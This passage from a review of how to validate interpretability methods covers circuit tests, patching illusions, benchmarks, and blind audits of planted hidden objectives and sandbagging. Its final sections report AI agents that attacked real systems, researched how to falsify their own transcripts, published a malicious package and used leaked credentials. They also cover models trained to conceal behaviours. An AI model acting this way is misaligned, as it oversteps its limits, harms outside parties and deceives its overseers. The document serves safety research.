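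Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two copies of the same mechanism and either is enough. One copy alone would be perfectly faithful, yet half of the explanation would be missing. To detect this, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the model M, and measured

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

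If the model has a second copy of some heads that the circuit lacks, removing those heads from both will break the circuit but not the model. The gap between the model's and the circuit's performance was small when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, such as all the name movers. But searching for the worst sets revealed gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference.

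The minimality test checks whether every head is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose prior removal would reveal its contribution. With that set removed, removing the head itself always changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though for some heads the change was little more than 1%.

Removing all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over the copying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no part in the behaviour.

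Judging by faithfulness alone would also have led to choosing the wrong circuit. A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit came within 0.46. Only the completeness test showed that the simpler circuit was the poorer explanation.

The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should increase its error rate. They tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. They acknowledge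 that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

Readers who remember only the 87% can easily miss their other concessions. They write that the circuit fails the most challenging tests. They did not understand what directs the attention of the heads in the second step, and they left out some checks for lack of time. They also hardly studied the MLP layers, the model's other main components, although removing all but the first made the task impossible.

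### How the ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) rescored the same circuit with different settings, for example by ablating the connections between components (edges) instead of whole heads.

| Change in method | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
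| Use activations from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was significant only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every word position, not only at those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Test sentences that name the giver first instead of second | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

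The version that best matches the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that such a score would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in their circuit and might have led them to a different one.

The last row of the table comes purely from arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.4 and 1.0. Averaging the differences first gives 2.2/2.05, or 107%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 85% and 1,000%, which average 543%. On the real sentences, a few percentages were in the tens of thousands. Even without these extremes, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

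Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If researchers replace activations with averages over similar sentences, the ablated components still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. If they use zeros, that information is lost, and the circuit must also include the components that determine that a name should come next. This is a good reason to accept different ablations for different claims, but it doesn't justify the sensitivity to the order of averaging, which has nothing to do with the task. Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

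### Hypothesis tests

A score of 87% has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests, three of them strict:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to perform better.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the model's.
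- Minimality: removing any of the circuit's connections matters more than removing a random connection added for comparison.

They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two circuits that researchers had built by hand into small models passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. Wang and colleagues' circuit failed all three, as did another GPT-2 circuit, which completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

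Failing the equivalence test doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit is much worse than the model. The test counts how often the circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that was always 0.01 below the model would fail. A poor circuit could also pass the equivalence and independence tests, because their null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and there may be too few examples to reject it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

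The minimality result can be reconciled with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head mattered, because the two tests differed. Wang and colleagues tested heads, and could first remove other heads that might compensate for the one being tested. Shi and colleagues tested single connections in an otherwise intact circuit. They could remove about 20% of this circuit's connections, and about half of those in the circuit for years, without much loss of faithfulness.

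Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones, to see how faithful a circuit would be if its location were chosen by chance. Wang and colleagues' circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is strong evidence that these heads are special, but not that they are the whole mechanism and include nothing superfluous.

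Measuring the damage from removing a circuit was less reliable. Shi and colleagues removed components by replacing their activations with activations from altered sentences, and removing the two GPT-2 circuits sometimes did more damage than removing the entire model. They conclude that this measure alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

### Variation across data and settings

These tests take a circuit as given and don't show whether the same method would find it again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined this for a family of automatic methods that score every connection, average the scores over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring connections. They used three tasks and three models: GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

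In GPT-2 small, a connection's effect varied greatly between sentences even when measured with exact patching, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. The faster methods that researchers use in practice estimate these effects from gradients, and the standard deviations of those estimates often exceeded the mean.

They then drew 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, found a circuit from each and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits:

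overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits with 20 connections each would overlap by about that much if they shared 14. Rephrasing the prompts gave a higher average, 0.80.

Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On the task of predicting a later year, one configuration for the instruction-trained Llama model produced a circuit with 28 connections and another produced one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086). Yet they were about equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of the inputs, so a paper reporting either one would have looked equally well supported.

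Some of the other comparisons are less informative because the circuits were poor to begin with, and poor circuits are likely to differ from each other. For indirect object identification in the same model, the circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of the inputs. The measure also counts every connection equally, so the circuits could share a stable core even when their other connections change, as the paper acknowledges.

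Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend reporting the overlap from at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They caution that instability doesn't prove there are several equally good explanations, because some of it may come from limited data or crude approximations, which researchers could improve.

### Many explanations for one small network

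To find out whether the evidence can ever single out one explanation, researchers need a network small enough to check them all. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, for example:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

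These are different algorithms with identical outputs. An explanation has to state which one the network uses and where each step takes place.

A search of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. The neurons in each circuit could be labelled with logical operations such as "and" and "or" in an average of 536 ways consistent with the activations, giving about 45,500 labellings in total.

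They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. To test a set of neurons, they replaced its activations with those from another input, made the matching replacement in the algorithm, and measured how often the two outputs agreed. This measure is called interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 ways of assigning steps to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so the test did not settle which algorithm the network used.

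XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to tell explanations apart. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

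Méloux and colleagues accept that language models are very different from these networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also consider whether the problem matters, since a practical user may be content with any of several explanations that predict and control a model's behaviour equally well. That is reasonable within the range of inputs and interventions tested, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations fitting the same evidence can make completely different predictions outside that range.

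### Flexible mappings and random networks

In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues matched steps of an algorithm to particular neurons. In larger models, researchers usually allow a step to be spread over many neurons. They train a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, with separate coordinates for each step. Then they swap a coordinate's value between two inputs, convert the result back into activations and let the model finish. Most studies use only linear maps, roughly rotations of the activation space, because researchers assume that models store information along straight directions.

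Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof's main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that some activation in each layer leads to each possible output.

If a network's activations still distinguish every sentence, a sufficiently flexible map can calculate the algorithm's intermediate step from them and put the result in one coordinate. After researchers swap that coordinate's value, the map can convert the result back into an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The network only has to preserve its input and respond to the activation the map supplies.

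Sutter and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification with the Pythia language models. Their algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a flexible map, accuracy on test sentences reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Control tasks reveal the same weakness in large probes, and this result shows that intervening on the model does not remove it.

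Linear maps did distinguish between models, approaching perfect accuracy only once the model had learned the task. For the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. The complexity a map needs to succeed is therefore informative, particularly alongside the result for random weights.

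This does not justify using linear maps for everything, since other studies have found concepts that models seem to store non-linearly, and a linear map would miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. A paper that reports a match should at least state its assumption about how the model stores information, since its conclusion depends on that assumption.

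### Patching through a dormant pathway

Even linear patching can mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They examined experiments that patch only one direction v within an activation. If A and B are the activations for two inputs, and v has length 1, patching from A into B gives

patched B = B + (A·v − B·v) v

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with value A = (1, 0) on one input and B = (−1, 0) on another. The first coordinate differs between the inputs, but later parts of the model don't use it. The second can change the output, but it is zero for both inputs. Patching either coordinate from one input to the other therefore doesn't change the output.

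Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The formula gives

patched B = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, which it was not for either input, and the output changes. The direction only combines a difference that the model ignores with a pathway that is normally dormant, but it seems to store the feature that distinguishes the inputs. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect can easily find such combinations.

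In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names in indirect object identification, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They also found a direction elsewhere that held up under further experiments, so they do not reject the method altogether.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but credited the examples with moving the field forward.

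The algebra allows another reading. The same two coordinates can be described as two diagonal directions that both carry the feature and normally cancel each other out. Patching one of them disrupts this cancellation, so on this reading the patched direction is a real part of the computation. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair.

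Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once researchers state what an explanation is for, because the reply defends directions that predict and control behaviour. That is enough for someone who wants to steer a model. But a paper claiming that the model ordinarily uses the direction must also assume that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and Lin and Liu want such papers to state that assumption. One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, then patch again. In the example above, this leaves only the second coordinate, and the effect disappears.

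The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to find where GPT models store facts, then changed individual facts by making small edits to the weights there. A successful edit does not confirm that the fact was stored in those weights. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits also work in weights where the fact is supposedly not stored, so locating a fact did not predict where editing it would work.

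Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to this kind of weight edit. An edit can therefore also work by opening a dormant pathway. Editing can still help correct a model, but a successful edit does not show where the model stored the original fact.

### The dispute over group multiplication

Disagreements about mechanism can persist even when the networks are small and the task is purely mathematical. In several studies, researchers trained networks to multiply elements of a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined. For example, the possible shuffles of five cards form a group, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. The network receives two elements and has to output the result of combining them.

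Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, and Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, both tried to explain how networks perform group multiplication. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, report that both papers passed peer review and seemed credible, yet reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. They add that a third paper later brought the two accounts into one framework and found that each was partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made their results impossible to compare directly.

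Lan and colleagues use the case to argue for public review that continues after publication, with replications, failed experiments and criticisms collected in one place. They hope it will lead to guidelines for auditing. Such review might have revealed the contradiction sooner, but someone would still have had to do the work of the third paper. Researchers can do part of that work earlier by finding an intervention for which their explanation and a rival one predict different results, then testing both predictions on the same network.

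## Testing methods where the right answer is known

The two papers on group multiplication could contradict each other because neither team had a correct explanation to check its own against. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from a case they already understand, hiding the answer from whoever applies the method, and counting what comes back:

- hit rate = true items reported / all true items
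- false alarm rate = false items reported / all false items

When researchers know the right answer, they can measure a method's hit rate (the share of correct items it reports) and its false alarm rate (the share of incorrect items it reports). Both rates matter, since a method that reports everything has a perfect hit rate. The items might be connections in a circuit, regions of an image, or models that may have a hidden behaviour. The known answers can come from networks built to follow a given algorithm, from fields such as medicine where experts know what to look for, or from models in which researchers have planted a behaviour.

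### Networks that follow a known algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The programmer knows what every component does, so a wrong explanation is easy to recognise. But most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained network, so a method that works on compiled networks may fail on trained ones.

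In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary-looking networks to follow known algorithms. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they swapped a step's value between two inputs, made the matching swap in the network, and adjusted the weights until the network's output agreed with the algorithm's. An earlier version of this training stopped there, which left the unassigned components free to affect the output. Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. They produced 86 small networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

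Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, on circuits mostly found by hand, found no clear difference between the two. A faster method based on averaged gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC. They conclude that it is as good, but 16 small networks may be too few to reveal a difference.

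Even here, the right answer is not perfectly known. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the intended circuits did affect the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but point out that many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable. Building such a benchmark involves a trade-off, because a network trained normally may not learn the intended algorithm, and a network forced to learn it may be unusual in other ways. The networks in *InterpBench* had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they matched the algorithms perfectly. The small gradients may explain why two of the gradient-based methods did badly.

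### A shared benchmark for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a public benchmark with fixed tasks, models and metrics. One track compares methods for finding circuits. Its main metric builds on the circuit score from the previous section, here written f, which is 1 when the circuit does as well as the whole model:

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

C_k is the circuit a method produces when allowed to keep a share k of the model's connections, so a method does not have to commit to one circuit size. The best possible distance is zero. Mueller and colleagues know the true circuit for one extra network, which was trained in the same way as those in *InterpBench*. For this network, they report each method's AUC for telling the circuit's connections from the rest. The table gives some results for indirect object identification.

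| Method | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (distance, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Averaged gradients, taken at the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

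Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together. Information flow routes, which use vector similarity instead of interventions, found the true connections about as well as the gradient estimate, but their circuits reproduced the models' behaviour far less well. So a good distance is weak evidence that a method has found the real circuit. With only one known circuit, though, the ranking in the first column could easily change on another network.

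The distance also depends little on how well small circuits perform. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and join the points with straight lines, so 80% of the score comes from circuits with at least a fifth of the model's connections. A method whose circuits reproduced none of the model's behavior until they contained more than 2% of the connections could still score about 0.03.

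The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The best method used the proposed algorithm to learn directions, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. The algorithm is a hypothesis in this track, since nobody built these models to carry the 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark improved substantially with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can find an algorithm even in a random network, so these scores need to be compared with scores from models with random weights before they count as progress.

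### Checking explanations against expert knowledge

In medicine and biology, experts often know which part of an input should matter. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) tested how well seven saliency methods located signs of disease that radiologists had outlined in chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists did the same task as a human benchmark. GradCAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than this second group. GradCAM fell furthest behind on signs that were small or had complicated shapes, and it did better when the network was more confident.

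This is strong evidence against using such maps to show doctors where a disease is. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because a faithful map would also fail this test if the network relied on something like the scanner mark. The link with confidence fits either explanation, since a network with low confidence may not have detected the disease.

In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) measured faithfulness separately from agreement with biology. They had a language model extract information from 3,575 genomics papers, and one of the researchers checked 100 of them. By this count, 86% of the papers used only one interpretability method, and nearly half judged its output by eye.

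They then ran their own benchmark with three DNA models and five methods. The task was to predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that helps switch genes on and off, binds to a stretch of DNA. These proteins recognise short patterns called motifs, and a public database records where experiments have found them. The researchers asked three questions:

- Do the methods agree? The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.373, and one pair was slightly negative.
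- Are they faithful? In a deletion test, integrated gradients did best for most of the proteins, but no method was consistently good.
- Do they find the motif? For CTCF, a protein with a long, clear motif, the typical overlap with the true site was above 0.5. For two others it was between 0.2 and 0.4, and for SP1 and TBP it was close to zero with every method.

The methods do disagree, but Zhou, Huang and Li slightly overstate how much. The closest pair had an overlap of 0.494 between their top 20 positions, by the same measure used for pairs of circuits. Two lists of 20 with that score have about 13 positions in common, but Zhou, Huang and Li describe this as agreement on fewer than half.

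The results for SP1 and TBP show why it helps to have both kinds of test. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model could predict binding from the mix of letters without detecting the motif. A faithful map would then miss the motif, as all five maps did. But the deletion test cannot confirm this explanation, because one model's predictions for these two proteins stayed almost certain for most of the test, whichever method chose the positions to mask. They therefore did little to show which map was right. Researchers could instead scramble only the motif, without changing the mix of letters. If the prediction stayed the same, the model was not relying on the motif.

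### Blind audits of planted behaviours

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know that it is there and how it got there. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models (the models that score answers during training) would rate highly, including things no user would want. Four teams then investigated it without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

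The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its hidden objective. The exercise cannot show how much the interpretability tools added, because no team had the weights without the data. Measuring that would have required another team with the data and the prompts but no access to the activations. The exercise also could not measure false alarms, because the teams investigated only one model and it did have a hidden objective.

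*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models, which did not sandbag, or hide an ability during a test. At the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had 160 person-hours to work out which, using prompts, transcripts and probes. The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the sandbagging models but missed the other, and it wrongly accused all three innocent ones. After a further phase in which the team could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

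Someone tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, and one or none right about 19% of the time. The results therefore don't show that the team was worse than chance, and five models are far too few to estimate an error rate. They do show that experienced investigators can confidently accuse an innocent model, a mistake that can't occur in an audit without innocent models. The researchers later tried sparse autoencoders and other methods when they already knew the answers, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues caution that this is not strong evidence that the team could have won with them.

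### Comparing tools across many models

Human audits are slow, and nobody can repeat one after learning the answer. Newer benchmarks use AI agents as investigators. *AuditBench* has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models were also trained not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

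An agent that could only chat with the model found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to activations, by having another language model write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue as plain text. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on models trained more strongly against confessing. The researchers found that noisy output could distract agents, and that agents could see the right clue but fail to draw the right conclusion.

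On one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with SAE features, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two prompting tools. A report that gave only the first two results could misleadingly present SAEs as a striking success. *AuditBench* also counts a run as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses is right, and every model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not penalise false alarms.

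Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with three kinds of models that use a secret but deny knowing it. One kind gives advice suited to a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender. SAEs and the logit lens consistently helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue worked better.

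Prompting can do best in such comparisons because the model describes its own behavior well. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict more of that model's decisions. The table shows the agent's accuracy in percent, with margins of error of about 2 points.

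| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (based on gradients) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but with a search for rules of the right form | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

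Relevance patching was the best tool when the model's explanation was false or missing, and SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. The last row shows the score of a program that never looked inside the models. It was given only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a small decision tree, and it took a vote among the trees that fitted those decisions. Measured against this program, the gain from relevance patching shrinks to between 0.2 and 3.1 points. The program has an unfair advantage, because an auditor of a real model would not know the form of the rule, but its score shows that little of the agent's accuracy depended on looking inside the models.

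Relevance patching was more useful for identifying which facts the rule used. With no explanation from the model, its F1 score was 78.4 out of 100, compared with 68.0 for the program and 61.6 for the agent with only the ten decisions. Zhong and colleagues also checked the tools' raw output, which does not depend on how well the agent uses it. Gradient-based scores separated relevant from irrelevant facts with an AUC above 0.79, while scores from SAE features were at chance.

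### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training the model on that behaviour alone, which may leave unusually clear traces. In some earlier work, amplifying the average difference in activations between the altered model and the original was enough to expose the planted behaviour. A behaviour that emerged gradually in ordinary training might be much harder to find.

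In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts, in models in several ways and compared how often interpretability methods found them. They adjusted the training so that most of the models showed a given quirk about equally often, because a stronger habit would be easier to find. When they worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise, activation oracles and steering usually found it less often than in most other versions. They also trained fresh models to imitate the altered ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the imitators, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

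Diluting the training data with unrelated text did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, the quirk became harder to find in two, easier in two and stayed about as hard to find in four. The best results generally required a copy of the model from before the quirk was planted, which an auditor of a real model may not have. The study used models with about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

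A common reply is that failure on an easy case is still informative. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which struggle in their simplified setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models, and Gupta and colleagues make the same argument about circuits. The reasoning is

hit rate on natural behaviours ≤ hit rate on planted behaviours

so a low figure on the right is bad news, while a high one guarantees nothing. This holds only if planted behaviours really are easier for the method in question. The small gradients in *InterpBench* are a possible exception, because they may have handicapped methods that would work on ordinary networks.

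Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found signs that crude training can hide a planted behaviour from some tools as well as expose it to others. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method, because the originals had lost some of their ability to chat and their written reasoning had become easy to tell from the base model's. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Among 19 of the models with harmless quirks, it also revealed more in those that did better on a test of general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). These are correlations, but they suggest that the logit lens's failure in *Pando* may partly reflect damage to the models.

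Benchmark designers can reduce both problems by planting each behaviour in several ways at matched strength, checking that the model is otherwise normal, and adding models that went through similar training without acquiring the behaviour. They could also use faults that nobody planted. A developer that discovers one after release could give the old model, along with versions that lack the fault, to outside auditors who have not heard about it, and count how often each tool leads them to the right fault.

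## What an interpretability result must show to support a safety argument

A company deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator checking that decision, needs to know what an auditing tool's findings imply about that particular model, not just that the tool scores well on a benchmark. The more the safety argument relies on the tool, the stronger the evidence has to be.

### How developers use interpretability now

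In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. As Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and tests its progress on each with a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Nanda and colleagues advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. They still see a place for curiosity-driven work if it has a time limit and a proxy task to validate the result.

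Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction, from trying to understand a network's mechanisms completely to work that could affect safety at once or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

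So far, investigators have often had to work without internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used. The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words in either. A word search cannot rule out unpublished work, but neither report seems to have relied on the model's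 internals.

### An investigation that looked inside the model

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) does include internal evidence. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

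In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The evidence was that Claude kept calling the targets simulated in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation after trying several other methods.

| Method | Finding for Mythos 5 | Weakness |
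|---|---|---|
| Reading the written reasoning | It repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, and sometimes noted that its next step would work either way | Models don't write down everything that affects their actions |
| Rerunning the model from points in the transcript, with edited evidence | Clearer signs of the real internet made it acknowledge possible harm more often, but it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous | The edited situation may differ from the original in other ways |
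| Showing separate copies of the model single results from the incident | The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system | The copies lacked the earlier context, which could affect how they read the result |
| Asking follow-up questions | Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted more when told that no outside observer would see them | Answers depend on how the question is put |
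| Interpretability analyses of its activations | They "weakly suggested" that some statements conflicted with its internal state or were more confident than it | The result is weak and applies only to some cases |

The second and third methods test the explanation given in July through two predictions, neither of which held up well. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the targets were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. A fresh copy of the model should also have concluded that the targets were simulated, if the evidence really pointed that way.

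The internal evidence adds little to this. Without it, Anthropic could still have concluded that the model interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A stronger analysis would compare the activations from the incident with those from two groups of transcripts, one in which the model is plainly in a simulation and one in which it is plainly on the real internet. Investigators could then see which group the incident's activations resemble more, and how often the method misclassifies cases they already understand.

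In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on an exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's own researchers, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, recreated the test and questioned the model about it in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This is clearer evidence of a mismatch between the model's words and actions than the activations provided, and it required no access to the model's internals.

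### Safety cases and three uses of a result

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have used them for decades. At the top is a claim, such as "this coding assistant will not sabotage the company's software". Below it are the claims that it depends on:

- The assistant has no hidden tendency to sabotage code.
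- If it does have one, monitors will catch the sabotage before anyone uses the code.
- If the monitors fail, the assistant's limited permissions will keep the damage small.

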